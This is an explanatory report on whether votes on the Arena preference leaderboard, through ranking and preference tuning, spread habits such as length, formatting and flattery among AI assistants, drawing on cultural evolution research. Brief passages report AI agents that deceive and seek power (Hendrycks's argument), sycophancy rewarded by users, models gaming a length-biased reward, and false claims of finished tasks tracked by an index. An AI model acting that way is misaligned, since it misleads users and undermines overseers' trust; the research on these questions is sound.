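# Do preference leaderboards shape how AI assistants write?

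## How votes become rankings and reach training

A preference leaderboard ranks AI assistants by people's votes between two anonymous answers to the same prompt. The largest is Arena, which researchers in a group called LMSYS, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, LMArena, and is now called Arena. The assistants are large language models, programs that write replies to what people type. Their developers follow the ranking closely and also train their models on human judgments that resemble Arena's votes. If people tend to favour long answers, heavy formatting or flattery, both the ranking and the training could make those habits more common with each new generation of models. Whether this happens depends on the steps between a vote and a finished model.

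### From a prompt to a vote

A visitor to Arena types a prompt on any subject. The site picks two models, sends them the prompt and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, and then votes for one of them, declares a tie or rejects both answers by choosing "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters. Visitors can also choose two models to compare by name, but Arena's *FAQ* says those votes do not affect the ranking. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues also removed conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker, because a voter who knows the brand is no longer voting blind.

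Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Picking the better of two answers is also easier than grading each one. But votes don't record reasons, so someone who prefers an answer because it is correct casts the same vote as someone who prefers it for its tidy headings. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with those of expert raters. However, the 243,329 conversations that the site had collected by January 2024 averaged only 1.3 turns, so most voters had seen a single reply from each model.

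### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the blog post that launched the site, ranked nine models from about 4,700 votes. It used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings slightly after every game. In December 2023 Arena changed to the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that calculates one rating per competitor from all the wins and losses together. Chiang and colleagues considered it better suited to statistical estimation.

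The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor *m* a coefficient, written ξ. The probability that *m* beats a rival *n* depends only on the difference between their coefficients:

P(*m* beats *n*) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₙ − ξₘ))

If two models have equal coefficients, each has a one-half probability of winning. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. A vote that is unlikely under the current coefficients, such as a win for a much lower-rated model, changes the estimate much more than an expected result does. Chiang and colleagues also gave less weight to votes on pairs that the site showed often, so that those pairs would not dominate the result.

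The published numbers look like chess ratings because Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000. On the base-10 curve that Zheng and colleagues adopted from chess, the formula for two ratings R is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of decisive votes, meaning votes that name a winner, because 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)) is about 1/1.75, or 0.57. (With base e instead of 10, the same lead would give only 53%.) In the first table of 2023, the top model, Vicuna-13B, led the bottom one by 311 points, which gives an expected win rate of about 86%.

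The same arithmetic shows how much a writing habit could raise a model's rating. Suppose two AI models are equally good, but one uses formatting that wins it an extra seven votes in every hundred. The split goes from 50–50 to 57–43, and the formatting alone puts that model about 50 points ahead. The basic statistical model has a single coefficient for each competitor, so that coefficient reflects everything that affects votes, including both correct facts and bullet points. Arena has since added measured style differences to the calculation, a correction it calls style control.

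Ties are harder to interpret. Rating systems usually adjust both ratings after a tie, as though the voter had found the two models equal. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang et al., 2025) found that ties were 1.37 times as likely on very easy prompts and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. A tie may therefore come from an easy question that both models got right, and be weak evidence of how they compare on other prompts.

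A rating also has a margin of error. Beside each rank, Arena publishes a "rank spread", which gives the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow. The best possible place is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's own, so a model in third place whose interval overlaps those of the two leaders could really be first. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers found Bradley–Terry rankings accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and warned that a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026) requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard, and models usually get more.

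### How preference tuning works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. That makes it fluent, but not yet a good assistant. Preference tuning then trains it to produce answers that people, or a model imitating people, judge better. The classic procedure has four steps.

1. The developer collects comparisons. People see two answers to a prompt and mark the better one. They may be paid raters, users of the developer's own product or visitors to a public site. The pools differ greatly in breadth: Chiang and colleagues list 143 people behind a well-known preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, against 90,051 behind Arena's.

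2. The developer trains a reward model on the comparisons. This is a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward. Its training commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the rewards of two answers in place of the ratings of two competitors, and continues until the predicted winners match people's choices as well as possible.

3. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without it, the assistant can end up producing strange text that happens to score well.

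4. The developer compares the resulting candidates and releases one. People use it and judge its answers, and those judgments can go into the next round.

The second step matters most for style. A leaderboard gives each model a single score, while a reward model scores each answer from its text, so it can score answers that no person has read. It can also learn to reward any feature that tends to accompany winning, even if the raters didn't care about it. If the winning answers in the comparisons were usually longer, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the third step will then produce longer answers. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the assistant directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but they can also learn such patterns.

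Arena now builds its own reward models. It trained one for image generation on more than 3 million preference pairs and applies the same method to text. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it has used these models' scores in its rankings since 30 July 2026, under the name AutoEvals. A new model can therefore get a predicted rating at release, before many people have voted on it.

### Four routes from votes to style

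People's ratings on a web page affect how an assistant writes only when a developer acts on them. LMArena has told its voters that their preferences have already changed how developers train models and which models they release. This is the company's description of its own importance, and it combines practices that need different evidence.

A developer can use votes to choose which variant of a model to release. Arena lets developers test several variants of an unreleased model under separate anonymous labels. Once a variant has enough votes, Arena gives the developer the result privately and removes the variant from the site. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 this way under the codename "summit". If the variants differ in style and the developer keeps the highest scorer, the released model will have the style voters prefer even though nobody trained for it. *The Leaderboard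 Illusion* (2025) brought the practice of privately testing many variants to wide attention. Records of these tests can show how many variants a company tried, but not how much the score counted in its final choice, which may also have depended on cost, safety or coding ability.

Training on arena data is more direct, because developers tune models on the votes and conversations. Under rules LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024, a developer could receive battles that included its own model's answers, sometimes with the opponent's name hidden. Arena still shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models, with the stated aim of helping developers improve them, and it releases some battles publicly. Researchers could test the effect of arena data by training two copies of a model, one with the data and one without, and comparing how they write. This would show how the data can affect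 a model's writing, but not what any particular company did with it.

Developers also have feedback from their own users, who press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or choose between two answers inside the product. This feedback includes no Arena votes, but the users may well share the tastes of Arena's voters, so the resulting style could look the same. To the extent that user feedback is the main influence, closing every public leaderboard would change little. Companies hold most of the evidence about its influence and disclose it when they explain a training decision or a mistake.

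Finally, a developer can imitate a high-ranking rival by training on the rival's answers or by asking its own raters to prefer a similar format. Votes then matter only because they determine which rival the developer copies. The developer can also pick up habits that voters never rewarded, because it copies the rival's whole style. To detect imitation, researchers would look for distinctive habits that appear in one company's models and later in another's.

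These routes can operate together, and each is consistent with a finding that high-ranked models write long answers. Arena also lets developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, so some of a model's style on the site may come from those instructions rather than from training.

### Why developers care about rank

Arena is the best-known public scoreboard for AI models. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes it as "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles". Companies can use a high ranking as publicity with customers and investors. It carries more weight than a company's own test results because the votes come from strangers who don't know which models they are judging.

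Developers also pay Arena, which in September 2025 began selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, with detailed analysis of how its users judge their models. In its January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena (2026) attributed the demand partly to labs' need for feedback on how to improve their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by late June, more than three times the December level. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay according to use, so the figure does not represent fixed subscriptions.

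Investors have raised their valuation of the company just as quickly. In January 2026 they put in $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, nearly triple that of the seed round eight months earlier, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. In October they added $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which is a conflict of interest but not in itself evidence that any rating is wrong. It matters more for style that labs are paying for detailed knowledge of what voters like.

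Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since March 2026 the site has also turned 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Votes from these battles have counted since 12 May. These battles brought longer and harder prompts into the data, along with two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena did not explain the second bias. One possible explanation is that voters like a consistent style. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model.

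Newer rankings depend less on which answer people like. An agent leaderboard, open since 4 June, scores longer tasks by signs of success or trouble, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file or has to try again. In July, Arena added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, and in October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims of having finished a task. The main text leaderboard is still based on people's choices between two answers.

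## What cultural evolution research says about selection and drift

All the routes by which votes could affect style depend on copying. A developer may keep one variant and drop the rest, reuse last year's training data or imitate a rival's answers. Cultural evolution is the study of how words, names, tools and customs change as people copy them. Researchers in that field have long had to work out whether a habit became common because something favoured it or by chance. They borrowed much of their mathematics from biology, but it applies to anything that varies and is copied, whether or not genes are involved.

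### Three conditions for selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which *The Selfish Machine?* by Boudry and Friederich quotes in full. Individuals must vary, some variants must leave more offspring than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference. If all three hold, selection occurs, whether the individuals are finches, words or computer programs.

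For AI assistants, variation comes from the different versions of a model that a developer builds before a release. Their answers may differ in length, use of headings or warmth of tone because engineers tried different data or reward settings, or because training involves some randomness. Variation also occurs within a single model, which can write many different answers to the same prompt.

Assistants inherit writing habits through whatever developers reuse. Developers can carry over conversation data, reward models and instructions to raters, and they can use an older model to write or grade examples for the new one. A reward model that gives high scores to bullet points can lead every assistant trained with it to favor them, even if the company replaces everything else. Habits can also spread when one company copies another. Boudry and Friederich compare this to bacteria exchanging genes,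 and argue that the more it happens, the more tangled the lines of descent become and the less natural selection explains.

Model variants propagate unequally because companies release some and discard others. Users give feedback on a released model, others imitate it, and it often shapes its successor, while a discarded variant has much less influence. If a company always picks the variant that is cheapest to run, and cost is unrelated to style, its choice does not select for formatting, however much voters like it.

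These conditions are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich note that many ordinary markets meet them too, because products differ, descend from earlier products and sell in unequal numbers. So meeting them shows that selection can happen, but not how strong it is or which traits it favours.

### Measuring selection with the Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, shows how much of the change in a trait's average comes from selection. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* gives it in this form:

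Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of a trait in each individual, such as a formatting score, and z̄ is the population average. The relative fitness w is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the change due to selection, and it is positive when individuals with high values of the trait leave more offspring. The last term is the change due to biased transmission, which happens when offspring differ from their parents in a consistent direction. In that term, Δz is the difference between offspring and parent, and E means the average over all parents. According to *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, the equation applies to learning and culture as well as to genes.

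Suppose a developer builds four variants with formatting scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The plainest leaves no successors, the middle two leave one each and the most heavily formatted leaves two. The average score of the parents is 5. The successors score 4, 6, 8 and 8, so their average is 6.5. The variants leave one successor each on average, so w is just the number of successors, and the covariance is:

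Cov(w, z) = (0×2 + 1×4 + 1×6 + 2×8)/4 − (1 × 5) = 6.5 − 5 = 1.5

The successors copy their parents exactly, so the last term is zero. *The Price Equation Program* shows that the covariance is then the whole change.

Now suppose that every variant leaves one successor, but the company adopts a new chat window that displays bullet points well, and its engineers make every successor score 1.5 points higher than its parent. The average again goes from 5 to 6.5, but the covariance is zero and the transmission term accounts for the entire rise. Someone who saw only the two averages could not tell these cases apart.

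Luck can also produce a covariance. If the developer had drawn lots to decide which variant got two successors and which got none, the chance of exactly the same result would have been one in twelve, and half of all draws would have raised the average. *Price's equation made clear* warns that not every covariance is selection, although every kind of selection can take the form of a covariance.

### Habits that come along with others

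A habit can spread even if no voter likes it. Breeders know that choosing animals or plants for one trait tends to change others, and they predict the changes with the breeder's equation. For several traits at once, *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* writes it as:

Δz̄ = Gβ

The selection gradient β lists how strongly success depends on each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of the inherited variance of each trait and the inherited covariance of each pair, which is large when offspring tend to inherit the two traits together.

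Take formatting and length, and suppose that formatting has an inherited variance of 4, length has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 3 because the same training examples teach both. The developer's choices favour formatting with a gradient of 0.5 and ignore length, so its gradient is 0. The response in one generation is:

- formatting: (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0) = 2
- length: (3 × 0.5) + (9 × 0) = 1.5

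Answers become 1.5 units longer even though nobody chose them for their length. If longer answers were at a slight disadvantage, with a selection gradient of −0.1, length would still rise by 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 units. Length is a correlated trait here, meaning that it changes because it is linked to another trait under selection.

*Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses this arithmetic to separate direct from indirect changes in flowers that pollinators choose among. People who study chatbots have to make the same separation. When longer answers win more votes, voters may like length or something that usually comes with it, such as a fuller explanation. Arena's style control gives at best a partial estimate of β, since votes are just one influence on a release. G is harder to estimate because biologists can use pedigrees, while developers rarely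 publish enough about a model's ancestry for anyone to do the same.

### Random copying

Some variants become popular by chance. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) simulated a population in which a few new individuals in each round invented something new and the rest each copied a random member of the previous round, with no preference for any variant. Most inventions disappeared and a few became extremely common, but it was impossible to predict which. The resulting distribution was close to a power law, with many rare variants and very few hugely popular ones.

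Bentley and colleagues found the same pattern in American first names and in 35 decorative motifs on pottery from Neolithic Germany. The 1990 US census sample contained 4,275 different female names and 1,219 male ones, and from these counts they predicted that the curve for female names would be steeper than the male curve by 0.13. In baby-name records, the difference was 0.14. Patent citations fitted less well, following a power law only above about ten citations, perhaps because the rules require applicants to cite relevant patents they would otherwise have ignored.

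Archaeologists began testing artefacts against random copying in the 1990s, according to *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, by comparing the diversity of decorations on old pottery with the diversity that chance would produce. Random copying serves as a null hypothesis, the explanation researchers try to rule out before looking for a more interesting one. In *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004) found that random copying explained much of the change in the popularity of breeds in the United States over 50 years. Some breeds, however, need another explanation because they rose or fell far more than chance would predict.

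A good fit to random copying is still fairly weak evidence of drift, because selection can leave the same pattern if what it favours keeps changing, as Bentley and colleagues acknowledged. *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) reports that later researchers did find departures from drift when they looked at how quickly the most popular names replaced one another. Researchers therefore have to follow a habit over time, since a count of how many of today's assistants use bullet points would reveal little about why they do.

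### Drift and selection in English grammar

English grammar has a much longer record than chatbots. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, took 36 verbs with two competing past tenses, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", and counted both forms in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They then applied the frequency increment test, which geneticists had developed to detect selection. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, set out how it works. For each step from one period to the next, the researcher calculates:

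Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2v₁(1 − v₁)(t₂ − t₁))

Here v₁ and v₂ are a form's share of all uses at times t₁ and t₂. The denominator adjusts for chance moving a share more when it is near one half, and more over a longer interval. A rise from 50% to 60% in one period gives 0.14, while a rise from 10% to 20% gives 0.24, so the same ten points are stronger evidence against drift when the form starts rare. Under drift alone, the steps should average about zero, and a standard statistical test shows whether their average is too far from zero to be due to chance.

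Newberry and colleagues found evidence of selection in six of the 36 verbs, and estimated that 30% of such findings would be false alarms. Four of the six ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") were moving towards an irregular form. Drift was enough to explain the changes in most of the others. It was also stronger in rare verbs, because chance has a larger effect on forms that people seldom use. Chance could similarly have a larger effect on how AI assistants write if a small number of companies decide how most of them write.

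English speakers once said "Say they?" and "They say not", and later "Do they say?" and "They don't say". Newberry and colleagues could rule out drift as the cause of this change in negative statements and commands, but not in questions. They suggested that "do" first became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency. Similarly, a writing habit could become common by chance and win votes only after people had come to expect it.

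Newberry and colleagues also showed that random changes, averaged within a few long periods, can produce a smooth S-shaped curve, which linguists have often taken as a sign that something is driving a change. A steady rise in average answer length over four or five model generations could also come from random changes.

Whether a verb appears to be under selection can depend on how researchers divide up the years. Karjus and colleagues repeated the analysis with 13 divisions and usually found between three and seven verbs under selection, which supports the overall picture. But the verbs varied, and only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" showed selection under most of the divisions. The test also has little power when there are few time points, or when selection is so strong that the change is over almost at once. Both problems are likely with assistants, which have had few generations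 and can change completely from one release to the next.

Guerrero Montero and colleagues used a better approximation of drift and identified ten verbs as the most likely to be under selection, including "burn" and "spill", which Newberry and colleagues had attributed to drift. They also applied their method to Spanish words affected by spelling reforms in the 18th and 19th centuries, and located the dates of the reforms with good accuracy from word counts alone. The strength of selection does not reveal its cause, so they compared groups of words that a suspected cause should affect with groups that it should not. The equivalent for assistants would be to compare companies that follow the leaderboards with companies that don't.

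### Selection that nobody intends

Selection can also produce results that nobody wants. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) demonstrated this in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* by simulating a population of research laboratories. Each laboratory tested hypotheses, most of them false, and could publish positive results more easily than negative ones. Laboratories that put more effort into each study made fewer mistakes but finished fewer studies. From time to time an old laboratory closed, and a laboratory with many publications founded a new one with nearly the same methods as its own.

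Effort fell steadily, and false findings came to outnumber true ones in the simulated literature. Laboratories that took less care published more, so more of the new laboratories used their methods. No laboratory cheated or decided to be careless. When Smaldino and McElreath added replication studies, with a penalty for findings that failed to replicate, the decline in effort slowed but did not stop.

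A leaderboard rating could have the same effect as the publication count. Even developers who want accurate assistants could, by keeping whichever variant scores best, end up with assistants that are good mainly at winning votes. The simulation shows only that this could happen, because Smaldino and McElreath built inheritance and unequal propagation into it. The simulated laboratories also had no way to notice and correct the decline, whereas AI developers can read their own models' answers.

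### Natural selection or domestication

Scholars disagree about how well evolutionary theory applies to AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies and between armies will shape AI systems more than their designers' intentions will. Companies adopt whatever works best, including what they copy from rivals. An AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so Hendrycks expected it to do better. He predicted that after many generations the most successful agents will deceive and seek power, and that careful developers will not prevent this because less careful ones will outcompete them.

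Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. Evolution tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody controls which ones reproduce. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, yet people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient. The results of domestication depend on what the breeders want, and people still decide which AI systems to build and release. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would be dangerous.

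In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels draw a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They are more worried that AI is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. They point out that anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, and that platforms may favour engaging systems even when the original developer wanted docile ones. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that this is still breeding, but with many breeders. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a common plan, often without realising they were breeding anything.

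The two sides disagree less about writing style than they appear to. Boudry thinks that companies, regulators and customers push AI systems to be helpful and obedient, even to the point of sycophancy. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* describes a similar process, in which customers who like one model buy the next, rewarding both usefulness and sycophancy. Both are arguments rather than measurements, but neither depends on AI systems having goals of their own.

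Domestication therefore seems the better comparison for headings and flattery, especially what Darwin called unconscious selection. A farmer who keeps the animals he likes best can change a breed without planning to. Arena's voters are in a similar position, since each picks an answer, not the style of future assistants. The comparison also suggests that developers can breed a habit out once they notice it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, explain why developers may not notice. Breeders judge outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. They had catastrophes in mind, but the point about outward behaviour applies to flattery too. A voter who reads one warm, confident reply can easily see that it is pleasant but may be unable to tell that it is wrong.

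### Shared habits without selection

Another school of thought explains many shared habits without selection. In *How Darwinian Is Cultural Evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) argue that people seldom copy one another exactly. They reconstruct what they have seen or heard, and because human minds and surroundings are alike, their reconstructions tend to change it in similar ways. Over time the versions converge on certain forms, called attractors. For example, a story passed from person to person loses the details that are hard to remember, even if each listener hears only one version and no versions compete. This change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

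Language models can also change in this way. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two small models on text from their own previous generation, ten times in a row. Each generation started from the same original model, so only the text passed from one to the next. One measure was how consistently the models used similar sentence structures for similar meanings. Without selection, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the models' own biases, which grow stronger each time a model learns from another model's text.

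They also tried two filters. One kept a random 70% of the text, and the other kept the 70% that did best on tests such as question answering and summarising. Only the quality filter sustained the consistent structure. This design is useful for studying style because it separates the effects of selection from those of repeated copying and random loss. A similar experiment could filter the text by voters' preferences and measure formatting.

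Commercial assistants could converge in style for many reasons. Their developers train them on overlapping collections of web text and put them in similar chat windows, and many hire raters and give them similar instructions. If headings make an answer easy to organise and display well in the window, several companies could adopt the same style without copying one another or looking at a leaderboard. Attraction and selection can also work together, since votes may strengthen a style that models already tended to produce.

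### What a claim of selection has to show

To show that preference leaderboards select for a writing habit, researchers need four kinds of evidence.

1. Voters prefer the habit. The best evidence comes from showing people the same content with and without it, because in ordinary votes the habit may just accompany better answers. If it is a correlated trait, researchers must identify the trait that voters do prefer and show that the two are linked.

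2. Later models inherit the habit. Researchers can trace it through reused data or a reward model, or compare models trained with and without the suspected source. A habit of mentioning goblins that spread between models is unusual enough to be worth tracing in this way.

3. The trend is larger than a neutral baseline. If chance alone decided whether each new model wrote longer answers than the last, five companies would all release longer-winded models one time in 32. Even that figure assumes that the companies act independently, and they don't if they imitate one another. A useful comparison is with habits that voters don't care about, which should wander in no particular direction.

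4. Other causes cannot explain the trend. Answers may grow longer because models know more, because people ask harder questions or because a company's designers like a certain look. Experiments in simulated markets can hold such things constant, but they can't show what real companies did. For that, the timing and the differences between companies matter. If developers who ignore the leaderboards show the same trend at the same time, the leaderboards are probably not its main cause, though tuning on their own users' preferences still could be.

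## 2023–2025: length and formatting are found to win votes

By 2023, several research groups had noticed that preference tuning makes a model's answers longer, but most attributed this to a quirk of the training algorithm. Over the next two years, researchers found that length explained much of the apparent improvement from tuning and inflated scores on a popular benchmark, and that longer answers tended to win on Arena. The models they studied and many of their numbers are now out of date, but Arena still uses the kind of length correction they developed.

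### Length in early preference tuning

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tuned a small open model, Llama-7B, on three collections of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write one helpful reply and one unhelpful one. Lengths are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

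| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before tuning | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after tuning | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To estimate the share of the reward gain not due to length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after tuning within each bin. If the model had learned to write better answers, its reward should have risen among answers of the same length. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bins. That estimate is rough because tuning lengthened the answers so much that few bins held many from both before and after.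 When a stronger penalty kept the model closer to its original behaviour, the share not due to length rose, but only to 15%. Stack's share may be higher because its answers started close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

Here L is the target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 156 tokens scores the maximum of 1, regardless of content. Models tuned on this formula did about as well against the starting model as those tuned on a real reward model. The judges were other language models simulating human raters, and they may also have favored longer answers.

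But longer text was not enough by itself. When Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each WebGPT question and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model tuned for length won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the penalty for diverging from the original model had prevented repetition and padding, so the easiest way to write more was to describe things more fully. The added detail may therefore have been a side effect of training for length.

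The human and automatic judgments in the training data favoured length only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the WebGPT labels 55.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yet among answers to the same question, the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to training, during which the reward model scored the two answers in most comparisons almost equally and became confident only on a small number of easy ones, where the longer answer had usually won. In most of its confident mistakes, it had also scored the longer answer higher. A weak preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the reward model, which is then used to train the assistant.

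Singhal and colleagues tried to stop answers from growing longer during tuning by penalising long answers, leaving them out of training, or holding the model closer to its starting point. Answers still ended up longer than before tuning, and in some runs the reward never improved. Balancing the Stack comparisons so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked better. The tuned model's answers then averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before tuning, and the judges preferred them to the output of normal tuning. On RLCD, the same balancing left the reward model favouring longer answers almost as strongly as before.

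### A benchmark that rewarded length

Human votes take time to collect, so developers also test models with AI judges. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from Stanford University, gives a model 805 instructions of the kind people type into a chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, compares each answer with its own baseline answer and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The tested model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

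*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily raise that number by instructing a model to give more detail. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise but leave out nothing necessary. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, level with an older version of GPT-4 at 15.8%, but it scored 24.4% when asked for detail.

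Their correction estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

P(model preferred) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The model term is the difference in quality between the tested model and the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some requests being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length, but levels off when that difference is large, since the thousandth extra word should matter less than the hundredth. Dubois and colleagues fit all three terms to the judge's past decisions, then set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

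After the correction, the baseline model scored 41.9% when told to be concise and 51.6% when told to be detailed. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, because very short answers can leave out something useful. Models from the big companies, which tended to write less, generally rose in the rankings. Claude 3 Opus went from 29.0% to 40.4%. Open models that had gone through preference tuning lost the most, including a Mistral-based model from Snorkel, whose answers were nearly twice as long as Claude's and whose win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues thought this pattern was to be expected if the makers of open models had been exploiting the benchmark's bias toward longer answers, though they had no direct evidence of intent.

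The correction also raised the scores' rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement's p-value of 0.07 fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Arena did not yet adjust for style, so the closer match with its raw human votes suggests that GPT-4 Turbo gave length more weight than human voters did.

A correction for length can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length, and cut the rest to a few characters. A simple version of the regression attributed the poor results of the truncated answers to their length, and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced this to 12.2%.

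### Style control on Arena

By the summer of 2024 Arena's ranking had some puzzling entries. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Anthropic's much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* offered an explanation and a second ranking that adjusted for four features of each answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of headers
- the number of items in bold
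- the number of lists

The last three come from Markdown, a simple code that chat windows turn into formatted text. For each feature *f*, LMSYS calculated the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens comes to about 0.02 (20/1,020) when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but about 0.33 (20/60) when they are 40 and 20. LMSYS then rescaled each feature in standard deviations, a measure of how much it typically varies from battle to battle, so that the features could be compared.

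The rescaled differences, written *z*, go into the Bradley–Terry model alongside the coefficients ξ of the two competitors:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each γ is a style coefficient, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning. The computer estimates the γs and ξs together from the votes. It can separate them because a model's ξ is the same in every battle, while the length of its answer relative to its opponent's can vary from prompt to prompt.

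Suppose model X beats model Y in 55% of battles when their answers are equally long, and in 61% when X's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), are then 0.20 and 0.45. The difference, about 0.25, is the effect of length, and the 0.20 is X's lead with length held equal. That lead is worth about 35 points on Arena's scale. If X nearly always wrote the longer answer, the plain ranking would put it closer to 78 points ahead. Because the 0.25 comes from battles between the same two models, it is a within-model effect, meaning the link between a trait and winning that remains after allowing for which model wrote each answer. A pooled effect, calculated across all answers without that allowance, would also include any tendency of better models to write more.

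LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient, about eight times that of lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because answers with many lists also tend to be long and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length. Adding formatting to the regression hardly changed the coefficient for length. In 2024, at least, most of the apparent advantage of heavily formatted answers came from their length.

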